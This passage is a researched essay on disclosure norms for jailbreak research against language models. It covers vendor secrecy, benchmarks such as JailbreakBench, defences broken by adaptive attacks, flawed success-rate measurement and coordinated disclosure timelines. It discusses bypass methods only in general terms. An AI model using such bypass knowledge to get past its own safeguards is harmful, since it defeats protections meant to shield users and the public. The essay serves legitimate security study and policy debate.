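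The strong version is most common for weapons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that pay outsiders for bypasses concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any bypass without its consent, even one it has fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, so in practice participants in either programme can publish nothing without the company's permission. Testing models for nuclear risks is even more closed. According to Anthropic's documentation for its 2025 models, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates the models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and the agency gives the company itself only high-level metrics and guidance.

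Secrecy is easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for most subjects. Shevlane and Dafoe give nuclear engineering as an example of knowledge that helps attackers much more than defenders, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The same reasoning wouldn't support withholding a bypass that makes a model produce insults.

The strong version would also take testing tools away from defenders if it were applied to all attack research. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. This assumes that attackers can build good tools themselves, which is likely for a state but doubtful for a lone amateur. It also doesn't rule out giving the tools only to vetted defenders, although vetting would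 exclude some people who could have used them well.

### Who decides, and who can check

Any withholding policy needs someone to decide what is too dangerous to publish, and the people best placed to judge often have an interest in the answer. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders see publication as a threat because access to secrets gives them status and power. Researchers have the opposite bias, because their careers depend on publishing.

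Developers' judgments of bypasses in their own models are especially open to doubt, because developers like to advertise that their models withstand testing and usually grade the severity of reported bypasses themselves. AI Frontiers reports that they listen to FAR.AI but contest its assessments, and decide unilaterally when to update their safeguards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Navaie of Lancaster University (2026), proposes a more formal arrangement with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for adjudicating information hazards. That would at least let outsiders examine the decision.

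Withholding the recipe also prevents other people from reproducing a finding. Laurent Laborde, an independent researcher, accepts this drawback for his own work. His *The Responsible Disclosure Problem in AI Safety Research* opens with the claim that "The most important findings are the ones we can't publish", and he concedes that he can only try to convince readers that the danger is real, which leaves them unable to tell a major discovery from a mistake.

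Withholding bypass recipes may prevent less checking than one might expect, because safety researchers don't often verify each other's work. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was tiny, only three of the papers were about adversarial testing or safety evaluation, and Navaie coded them all himself. Even if such checks are rare, a published recipe lets a sceptic try it later.

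When a finding stays private, outsiders can struggle to check it even when the stakes are high, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government's letter didn't specify its concern. The report on the alleged bypass wasn't public. Anthropic had shown a copy to security specialist Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In comments quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the model had only done ordinary defensive work.

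Officials disagreed, saying that the National Security Agency had confirmed the bypass and that they didn't intend to argue about its seriousness, according to The Geek's *Власти США требуют от Anthropic закрыть все способы обхода ограничений Fable 5*, a Russian summary of Wired's reporting. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives had signed an open letter against the restrictions. If Moussouris was right about who had seen the report, nearly all of them signed without reading it. On 1 July, Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* reported that the White House had cleared both models.

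People usually worry that secrecy will let a developer deny a real problem. In this case it also let a government act on a problem that may have been trivial, and the developer had no public document that could settle the matter. A paper that disclosed only the bypass's existence and class wouldn't have settled it either, because the two sides disagreed about what the model had done and how much that helped an attacker.

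Denial by the developer remains a serious risk in ordinary cases. If a researcher has promised permanent silence, the developer can call the bypass minor or put off the repair without anyone producing evidence to the contrary. The controlled review that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends could help. If the researcher keeps timestamped evidence in secure storage, an independent reviewer can confirm the finding and establish who made it first.

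The arrangement depends on the quality of its reviewers. MLCommons has so far reported only one review of its own attack code, by one of its member organisations. Its benchmark's co-authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which develop AI models. A sceptical outsider would probably want a reviewer with less at stake.

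## The view that findings should be published even without a defence

Many people in computer security distrust any arrangement that leaves evidence of a flaw with a few insiders. According to Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, security researchers spent decades establishing that openness usually protects a system better than concealment, often against pressure from industry. People who want bypasses published, with or without a remedy, draw on that history. They accept that a published bypass can help an attacker, but they think silence does more harm, because the weakness exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and the people who rely on the safeguard may be the last to find out.

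### Kerckhoffs's principle without a key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not require secrecy, so that it would cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users choose, has to stay hidden. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later said more bluntly that one should assume the enemy knows the system.

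The principle is practical because users can easily change a key if the enemy captures it. If their security instead depends on hiding the whole design, they need a new system once the design leaks.

The safeguards on a language model have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. An attacker doesn't know which requests will get through, and the developer usually doesn't either. The developer didn't choose those gaps and can't swap them for new ones after a leak. It has to repair the safeguard itself, which is the difficult situation that Kerckhoffs wanted armies to avoid.

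Supporters of publication say that if a safeguard fails as soon as somebody describes its weakness, it was never secure. Supporters of withholding can answer that obscurity may be much of the protection available until somebody builds a better safeguard. Kerckhoffs's principle, that designers should build systems that survive exposure, doesn't settle whether a researcher should expose a system that won't. To justify doing so, supporters of publication also need to show that exposure leads to better safeguards or more careful use.

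Hall and colleagues agree that hiding a design can slow attackers down, but object to relying on it as the main protection. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle itself. The principle requires a system to withstand unhindered probing, which makes security look like a game biased in favour of attackers. The developer of a closed model can limit probing by monitoring accounts, so obscurity gives the model some protection, though it gives an open-weight model much less.

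Publishing exactly how a safety classifier works could also make it worse at its job. Hall and colleagues point out that many AI systems optimise for a measure that stands in for the real goal, and that people game a measure once they know it. A classifier's score is such a measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security research. They also mention a suggestion that AI is closer to biosecurity than to computer security, because its weaknesses are similarly hard to fix. If so, the history of computer security is a less reliable guide than supporters of publication assume.

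### False confidence

When nobody publishes attacks, people may go on trusting protections that don't work. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymised data. Organisations used to post viewing histories, census data and student records online, believing they had removed anything that could identify a person. Experts had doubted this for years, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers identified people in the published data.

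Nobody has since found a way to make anonymisation perfect, and the data already online stayed exposed. The attacks were still useful, because organisations seem to have become less willing to publish data that could hurt people if they were identified in it. This is a good precedent for publishing without a defence, since the remedy was to stop relying on the broken method.

*The Research Value of Publishing Attacks*, a 2012 article by Basin and Capkun in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar point about other systems. Awareness of an attack may lead the owner to withdraw the system from service, or other people to design something better. They think this is especially valuable for new technologies, where policymakers may not realise how immature a system is. Withdrawal doesn't always depend on publication, though, as Claude Fable 5 went offline over a bypass report that the public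 had never seen.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the most prominent recent statement of the argument in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past all 12 of the defences they tested, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. In their ethics statement they accept that somebody could misuse their automated attack, but conclude that withholding the results "would be more dangerous", because researchers and companies would go on building and installing defences that offer "only a false sense of security".

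This reasoning is strongest when a claim of safety is already in print, as it was here. A company might install one of the 12 defences after seeing its reported attack success rate of close to zero. Announcing that the defences had failed would have been enough to warn the company, but Nasr and colleagues also published their methods so that others could test defences properly. Their ethics statement doesn't estimate how much the methods would help attackers, so readers can't check their judgment about which danger is greater.

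The team was also unusually well placed to make that judgment. It included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For its study with human testers, it told every provider whose service it used about the purpose and scope of the work. A researcher who hasn't spoken to any developer can't rely on the same statement to the same extent.

### Checking what developers claim

Supporters of publication also argue that people other than the developer must be able to test a safeguard. Most users can't judge one for themselves, and some use a system that an employer or public agency chose for them.

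Encryption presents the same problem, and Hall and colleagues describe how security researchers dealt with it. When the US standards agency NIST wants a new cryptographic method, it runs a competition over several rounds and requires every candidate to publish a full description, so that anyone can try to break it. Companies then use the surviving methods, even in products whose wider design they keep secret. People who shop online benefit from the many experts who have attacked these methods, even if they don't understand the mathematics. Programmers have a similar saying about software, that bugs are easy to find when enough people look for them.

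The safeguards on commercial chatbots go through no such competition. Customers mostly have the developer's own figures and whatever outsiders publish. A bypass paper can show that a safeguard fails where the developer said it would hold, which is useful even if the paper offers no fix.

Outside scrutiny has its limits. Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's caution that opening a program's source code improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. Closed models are also hard to check because they keep changing. Someone who tries a published bypass and gets a refusal can't tell whether the company has fixed the weakness or the original paper was wrong. Results on open-weight models are easier to verify, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact version that failed.

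### Attacks as tests for new defences

A team with a new defence needs attacks to test it on. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, complain that many researchers withhold their prompts or their code, so others cannot reproduce the results. A defence team then has to rebuild each attack from its description, and a poor reconstruction will make the defence look better than it is.

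JailbreakBench publishes prompts from four existing attacks, along with the models' answers and a verdict on whether each attack worked. All the attacks target the same 100 harmful requests. The benchmark also includes five simple defences, a common scoring method and a public leaderboard.

Chao and colleagues shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before they released anything. They then gave three reasons for making the collection public:

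- The code for most of these attacks was already public, so malicious users could produce such prompts themselves.
- Models learn from the web, so most of the information that the prompts obtain is available through a search engine.
- Developers can train models on the prompts to make them more resistant, so the collection should help to make models safer.

Within two months of the benchmark's preliminary release, several other groups had adopted parts of it, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5.

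A fixed collection is a weak test, however. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing defences on old prompts, because a defence can do well on familiar attacks and fail against one designed for it. Chao and colleagues themselves describe the success rate of reused prompts as only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and ask for attacks tailored to each defence. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich co-wrote both.

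Old prompts can therefore expose a bad defence, but blocking them doesn't show that a defence is good. A convincing test needs new attacks designed for that defence, which defence teams can build more easily if attackers have published their methods. This strengthens the argument for openness, but publishing a general method for finding bypasses is riskier than publishing prompts that developers have already seen, because the method is more useful to an attacker.

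### Techniques that are already public

Two of JailbreakBench's three reasons are that a release adds little to what attackers have. In *Thoughts on Offensive Security Research*, 0x0atang (2017) quotes an older version of the argument, that honest people need to know about a weakness because "the dishonest are tolerably certain to be the first to apply this knowledge". On this view, secrecy mainly keeps potential victims ignorant.

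The case for telling honest people about a weakness depends partly on who they are and what they can do about it. The owner of a bad lock who reads about its weakness can buy another, but a person who receives a fraudulent letter written by a chatbot may never have used it and can't change its safeguards. The people who can act on a published bypass are developers, businesses deciding whether to use a model, and perhaps regulators. A private report could reach the developer, but only publication is likely to reach the others.

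Publication also does little extra harm if attackers could easily have found the technique themselves. But defenders usually know such a technique too, so this is a stronger argument that a paper is harmless than that it is useful.

JailbreakBench added to what was already public. The attack code may have been available, but Chao and colleagues say that many of the finished prompts were not, which is partly why they built the collection. One of their four attacks needed an average of about 256,000 queries per request on an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads the results can skip that work. The leaderboard also ranks attacks by success rate, which creates the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

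The point about search engines was reasonable in 2024, when Chao and colleagues made it about a limited set of requests, such as one for a phishing email, and tested models no stronger than GPT-4. It doesn't apply to a model that can find unknown flaws in a company's software, because a search engine can't find flaws that nobody has written down yet.

### The objection to compulsory defences

Supporters of publication think that if a conference rejected every paper on bypassing AI refusals that didn't include a tested defence, it would lose valuable findings and end up with some poor defences.

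Breaking a safeguard and repairing it take different skills, and the people who do each often work for different employers. Zhang (2026) observes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that proving a system can fail is often an academic problem, while making it robust can become an industrial one. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less useful.

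Some weaknesses may have no known fix. In *Why I attack*, Carlini places vulnerabilities on a spectrum from those that are easily patched to those that are not. A rule requiring a defence would be easiest to meet for the easily patched ones and would tend to exclude papers about the others, which users arguably have more need to hear about because no fix is coming.

Some researchers can both find ways past refusals and build defences against them. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents a bypass method in one chapter and a defence in the next. When Chao and colleagues tested that defence on an open-weight model, it cut one attack's success rate from 80% to 4%, but another's only from 90% to 73%. Even researchers who can do both may therefore have only a partial defence to offer.

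Outsiders also lack the access to install a defence for a closed model's other users. They can put a filter around the model and measure what it blocks, as Chao and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But they may not know whether the company already has something similar, since companies often keep their protections private, as Zhang notes.

A more serious worry is that compulsory defences would mislead people. Authors whose real result is an attack would be tempted to add a quick filter that stops that attack and little else. Zhang considers the objection that pushing for more defence papers could produce defences that are "premature, weak, or misleading". The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong in their designers' own tests, and those designers were presumably trying to build good defences. A defence written to satisfy a reviewer would probably be worse. It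 could also do harm, because protecting a model against one threat may weaken its privacy or its security against another.

Reviewers can't be relied on to sort good defences from bad ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) warns against publicising papers that make false promises of security, but it also describes reviewers who were too suspicious. In 2020 reviewers for the AI conference ICLR rejected a proposed defence as a simple extension of an older idea. Its designers asked how to attack it more effectively, and nobody answered.

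Some supporters of publication would add that a young field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, so it should expect more attacks than defences. Zhang takes this argument seriously but doubts that it excuses the whole imbalance. In 16 overview papers on AI security and privacy, Zhang counted citations to 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. The gap opened around 2016 and widened for several years, although one might expect a maturing field to close it. Zhang also examined four surveys on language models, of which three cite more attacks than defences and one cites fewer. Zhang proposes rewarding defence research better rather than publishing fewer attacks.

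These objections are convincing against a rule that requires every author to invent a defence, but authors who can't invent one can still offer a much simpler countermeasure. They can report a bypass to the developer without knowing how to repair models, and only the developer can change a closed model. If no fix is available, they can list the remaining risks, as the USENIX Security conference already expects.

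Such a list reduces risk only if it is specific enough to act on. A business that learns a filter misses harmful requests spread over a long conversation can limit conversation length or choose another product. Security engineers already write descriptions of this kind. Hall and colleagues explain that a good threat model states which attacks a system is not designed to withstand, so that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the system covers it. They have seen less of this in AI research, where people more often describe what their systems can guarantee.

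Researchers who tell the developer and say what users should stop relying on give up very little of the case for openness. They can still publish a failure that nobody knows how to fix, and say that no fix is known. Hall and colleagues defend attack papers as a benefit to security, but they write that simply describing an attack "is not sufficient". They expect authors to add some insight or mitigation, and to disclose the flaw in stages. The security tradition therefore offers little support to researchers who publish a full recipe without taking either step.

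## The view that most new bypass papers teach little

Hall and colleagues expect an attack paper to add some insight even if it offers no remedy. Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, thinks most new bypass papers don't. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an April 2025 blog post for the ICLR conference, he complains that they have little scientific value, which is a different objection from calling them dangerous. He compares the field to ImageNet, a competition in which research teams tried to label photographs more accurately than earlier entrants. He argues that bypass researchers now compete in the same way for slightly higher attack success rates.

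Rando accepts bypasses as a way to evaluate a security feature. The first papers showed that refusal training could fail when a user merely changed the input. Some later ones automated attacks, or found attacks that carried over from one model to another, and he counts those as real advances too. He objects to the papers that take a model with a known weakness, slightly alter a known method, and report a success rate 5% higher. Other researchers don't seem to need the improvement, since they still test defences with one of the early automated methods rather than its slightly stronger successors.

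### What would make a paper worth writing

Rando wants researchers to avoid new bypass work by default, unless they have a very good reason to do it. He expects a paper at a main conference to do the following:

- **Break something that is supposed to be robust.** The target should be a system trained to resist bypasses, and the test requests should violate the policy that the system is meant to enforce. Otherwise the result probably won't carry over to other systems.
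- **Reveal a new kind of weakness.** Another variant of a familiar rewording doesn't qualify. Nor does a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.
- **Explore a new threat model.** A threat model is a set of assumptions about what attackers want and what they can reach. New kinds of product, such as agents or models that process images and text together, create new ones.

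The post doesn't settle what to do when these tests conflict. A paper that breaks a supposedly strong defence with an old technique passes the first test but fails the second. It is probably still worth publishing, because people may be relying on that defence.

Novelty is also hard to judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, admit that the field has no clear standard for which attacks count as valid or novel. For example, a model that repeats harmful text the user has just typed has produced harmful text, but researchers learn nothing from it. The paper contrasts this with older research on image classifiers, where the attacker could change each pixel only by a fixed small amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, so researchers could compare two attacks directly. Someone attacking a chatbot can type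 anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. The comparison with ImageNet is therefore rather generous to bypass research, because ImageNet's contestants shared a set of photographs and a clear measure of error.

### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando thinks the history of buffer overflows is a better model. A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies more input into a region of memory than it can hold. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses the input carefully can take control of the program. "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a 1996 magazine article, explained how to do this.

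According to Rando, academics didn't go on to write hundreds of papers on yet another overflow attack. The contributions that mattered were new ways of exploiting the weakness or defences against it. One of the new attacks, return-into-libc, uses code already in the computer's memory, so it can work even if the system blocks the attacker's own code from running. The defences included stack canaries, which are marker values that show when something has overwritten the memory around them, and random placement of programs in memory.

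This history supports his tests less neatly than he suggests. *StackGuard*, Cowan's retrospective on an early defence, describes the 1996 article as a cookbook for a known but seldom used kind of attack. Threatpost's *Decades On, Buffer Overflows Still the Target* quotes a researcher who found part of the article's attack code nearly identical to that of an exploit published about a year earlier. The article might therefore have failed Rando's test of novelty. It contributed by explaining a known weakness so clearly that other people could work on it.

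Some of those people were criminals. Cowan recalls that attacks became rampant after the article appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the article caused them, but it suggests that a paper can teach a field a great deal and also help attackers. Choosing better research topics didn't end the problem either. Meer (2010), in *Memory Corruption Attacks, The (almost) Complete History*, found that public work on such attacks had peaked in the 1990s, while the flaws themselves were "far from being hunted into extinction".

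Academics may also have stopped writing about basic overflows for a simpler reason. Once computers had canaries and similar protections, old attacks often failed, and researchers needed a new idea to get any result at all. A small variation on an old bypass still works against many chatbots.

### Replies from other researchers

Rando includes several objections from colleagues. One is that incremental work trains people, and that a larger community builds up knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer that people learn on problems where their work is more likely to make a difference. Whether that is realistic depends on how hard those problems are for a beginner. A student can test a variant of a known bypass through an ordinary chat interface, while many of the alternatives need far more computing power or access to a model's internals.

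Others told him that researchers judge their own impact badly, since nearly everyone believes their paper is the exception. Rando calls this a great point but still thinks his questions can help people reflect. He advises them to consult colleagues and outside reviewers while planning a project. This is sensible, because by the time a reviewer sees a submission, the researchers may already have spent six months on it.

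The objection that has held up best is that systems may be improving. Rando accepted in 2025 that they were getting more robust in practice, but attributed most of the progress to closed products with many protective components. He warned that every system had been broken in some way, and that closed products make it harder to tell whether anybody understands the underlying problem. The gap between models has since become very wide, as FAR.AI's leaderboard shows. If the strongest models really are hard to break, a new bypass of one of them is more informative than it would have been in 2025, and another bypass of a weak model is less informative.

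### High scores against weak defences

A large comparison of published attacks supports Rando's doubts about success rates. In *JailbreakRadar*, presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose 17 attacks from more than 200 on public lists. They tested these attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that the models were supposed to refuse.

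The attack with the highest average success rate, 87%, was also one of the easiest to stop. One lightweight input classifier cut its success rate to zero. The same classifier stopped nearly all the other attacks that start from prompts already in circulation, because those prompts resemble each other and differ from ordinary requests. Four attacks that build their prompts from scratch had lower initial success rates, 45% to 65%, but still succeeded 16% to 36% of the time with all eight tested defences running together.

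Chu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to prioritize attacks that don't start from known prompts over those that use automated search to vary them. These results are for attacks as published, and someone who redesigned one to evade the classifier would probably do better. Still, they show that a paper can report the best success rate in the field for an attack that is easy to defend against.

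### Why a gain of five points may be noise

Suppose a paper tests an old and a new method on 100 separate requests each, and the success rates come out at 50% and 55%. With true rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one such experiment to the next, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

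or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from roughly −9 to +19 points, so the new method could easily be worse. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of five points, the researchers would need about 1,600 requests per method.

They can do better by testing both methods on the same requests, since a request that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. Only the requests where one method succeeds and the other fails then matter. In the best case, the new method succeeds wherever the old one did and on five more requests. If the methods were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same method is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. That still narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and in real comparisons the differences rarely all favour one method.

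Small test sets are common, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list them among the main sources of noise in the field, along with inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation set-ups. They conclude that this noise can at times make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly.

### Comparisons that more data would not fix

Testing thousands of requests doesn't make two success rates comparable if they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. No medical journal would accept such a comparison, but they found the same mistake in well-cited bypass papers.

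In one paper, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the older method got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and counted as successful if any of them was harmful. A method that works only 1% of the time on a given request has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries, so the scores don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well an attacker could do without a bypass. They used the questions from an earlier version of the comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave many methods about 50 tries per question. They put each question, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2, one of the safest models in that comparison. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best bypass in the original comparison had scored 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others under 60%. The two experiments used different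 judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that sophisticated methods add little to repeated asking.

Repeating a plain request helps far less on better-protected models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave all the attacks within each family the same number of tries and included plain requests as a baseline. On Vicuna, a weakly protected model, plain requests succeeded 58% of the time with five tries and 98% with 80. On GPT-4o the figures were 7% and 11%. One family of well-known bypasses did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where none of its three methods scored above 1%. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained newer models to recognise these bypasses. A paper that tested a variant of them only on older models could report a high success rate for a method that does worse than a plain request on newer ones.

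Some of the test requests are also flawed. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for political requests, a category OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. They considered seven borderline and two plainly harmless. The adult-content category included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without any failure of its safeguards.

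Judges also make mistakes, and they make more of them on some models than on others. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $T$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $F$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$T\alpha + F(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose an attack truly breaks each of two models half the time. If the judge has $T = 0.90$ and $F = 0.30$ on the first model's answers, the measured rate is 60%. If it has $T = 0.76$ and $F = 0.16$ on the second model's answers, the measured rate is 46%. The first model looks easier to break, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. A rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and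 36% on Sonnet.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human verdicts on the same answers. On a set without obvious refusals, more than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The judging method from *JailbreakRadar* was also among the weaker ones. Mu ran both judges with a different underlying model from the one their designers used, so the originals may do better.

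A bypass can be correctly scored as a success and still produce a poor answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that bypasses which defeat a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. An attack can therefore have a higher success rate than others but give an attacker worse instructions.

### What follows for papers without a defence

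None of Rando's tests depends on whether a paper includes a countermeasure. An attack-only paper passes if it reveals a new kind of weakness or breaks a defence others were relying on. A paper that raises an old attack's success rate by five points and adds a quick filter against it may fail, because readers learn little from the attack and Rando, like Nasr and colleagues, wants strong evidence before anyone trusts the filter.

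Measurement problems also weaken the variants most, because a paper that contributes only a higher success rate contributes nothing if that rate is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen but doesn't try to measure how often. One well-documented case can show that a supposedly reliable safeguard fails.

Rando's view is much less help in judging which papers are dangerous. The papers he would most like to read are often the most useful to attackers. The same is true of the attacks that Chu and colleagues want researchers to prioritise, because those attacks survive current defences. Someone who wants bypass recipes withheld could agree with Rando about discouraging minor variants and still disagree with him about the best papers.

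A minor variant that teaches the field nothing may still be worth reporting privately to the company whose model it defeats.

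## The view that publication should follow a private report

Computer security has an established routine called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that AI developers should adopt this routine for bypasses. The leading security conferences already expect authors to follow some version of it.

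People who hold this view think the dispute between openness and secrecy is largely about timing. Publishing a way past refusals does the most damage while the safeguard is still broken, so the researcher should tell the developer first. But a developer who knows that nobody will ever publish has little reason to hurry, so the researcher should be free to publish eventually.

### From private report to publication

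A flaw in ordinary software usually goes through six steps:

1. The researcher sends the company a private report. The security firm Praetorian, for instance, first asks the company to set up encrypted email. If it hears nothing for seven days, it sends a description of the flaw unencrypted.
2. The company confirms the flaw by reproducing it, and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, which is the delay between the private report and publication. Traditionally it lasts a few months, and the researcher can still privately warn other companies whose products have the same flaw.
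4. The company releases a fix.
5. The company or a coordinator publishes an advisory, which tells users what the flaw is and how to protect themselves.
6. The company credits the researcher, who can now publish the details.

Security conferences themselves depend on this routine. Many manage their submissions with a program called HotCRP. In a security notice, HotCRP (2026) announced that attackers had exploited a flaw to download many papers submitted to the CCS conference. Two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL had separately reported a critical flaw that could have let an attacker run code remotely. HotCRP fixed both flaws and thanked the two researchers by name.

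An embargo can withhold the technical details of a flaw without hiding that the flaw exists. In October 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated an iPhone jailbreak at a conference in Paris. This kind of jailbreak removes the restrictions Apple builds into the phone and has nothing to do with language models. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026), Apple fixed most of the flaws about ten days later and credited Calif, which hadn't published the technical details. Apple's customers therefore knew early that the protection could fail, while attackers still had to work out how to bypass it.

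The same article shows why software companies sometimes want an embargo to continue after the first fix. On 28 September Apple fixed a separate flaw that attackers may already have been exploiting. Owners of its oldest supported iPhones had to wait another four weeks for the fix, even though Apple's public warning covered their phones too. Updating a closed AI model leaves no users waiting for a fix, so the embargo on a bypass can reasonably end soon after the developer installs a fix and checks that it works.

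A bypass may be hard to confirm, because models change and can answer the same prompt differently. A useful private report would therefore include the exact prompts, the model version, the date and the success rate, even though a cautious researcher would leave such details out of the public paper.

### Coordinators and the right to publish

A flaw may affect dozens of companies, and a researcher may not know whom to contact at any of them. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between. It accepts reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies, helps arrange embargoes and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. A coordinator would be especially useful for a bypass like the one from Italy that got past 31 AI systems.

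AI Frontiers describes coordinated disclosure as a compromise that researchers and companies reached only after a long struggle. Researchers agreed to give companies time to repair their products but kept the right to publish eventually, so no company could suppress a finding indefinitely. A coordinator strengthens that right because a third party then knows about the flaw and when the embargo ends.

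Non-disclosure agreements weaken the compromise. Companies increasingly attach them to bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first such programme, wonders why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". These agreements may last forever, unlike an embargo, which has an end date. A researcher who signs one may again need the company's permission to publish, which coordinated disclosure was supposed to end.

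Researchers can also abandon the disclosure process. Cherepanova (2026), in *Who's Really to Blame When a White Hat Goes Gray?*, discusses one who released exploit code after becoming frustrated with a dismissive process. She describes disclosure as a three-way relationship in which users are left exposed if the company and the researcher fall out. Users have no control over how the company treats researchers, so a researcher's frustration is a poor reason to skip the rest of the embargo, though it is a good reason for companies to answer reports.

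### An invented example

How long a researcher should wait depends on how quickly attackers would find the bypass on their own and how much faster the developer would work under public pressure. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a researcher publishes instructions for bypassing a closed model's safeguards. Attackers misuse them 10 times a day until the embarrassed developer fixes the flaw after 7 days, for a total of 70 misuses. If the researcher reports the bypass privately instead, the developer takes 60 days to fix it. Only attackers who discover it independently can use it during that time, and together they misuse it once a day, for a total of 60 misuses. The private report is therefore slightly better than publication.

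If the developer takes 365 days, however, the researcher's silence costs 365 misuses, and publishing at once would have been much better.

More generally, let $p$ be the number of misuses a day after publication and $t_p$ the number of days until a fix. Let $q$ and $t_q$ be the same quantities after a private report. The private report leads to less misuse if

$$q\,t_q < p\,t_p, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{t_q}{t_p} < \frac{p}{q}$$

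In the example $p/q = 10$, so the private route is better if it takes less than ten times as long as the public one, or less than 70 days.

The researcher can't know in advance how long the developer will take. A deadline limits the damage from guessing wrong. Suppose the researcher promises to publish after 90 days if there is still no fix, and publication again produces one within 7 days:

| What the researcher does | How the developer responds | Misuses |
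|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Fixes the bypass in 7 days | 7 × 10 = 70 |
| Reports privately | Fixes it in 60 days | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| Reports privately and never publishes | Fixes it in 365 days | 365 × 1 = 365 |
| Reports privately and publishes after 90 days | Waits for publication, then fixes it in 7 days | 90 × 1 + 7 × 10 = 160 |

The deadline greatly reduces the harm when a developer is slow, and adds none when the developer would have finished in 60 days. The threat of publication may also make a slow developer work faster, in which case the researcher never has to carry it out. But too short a deadline can increase misuse. If the researcher gives the 60-day developer only 30 days, the total rises from 60 misuses to 30 + 70 = 100.

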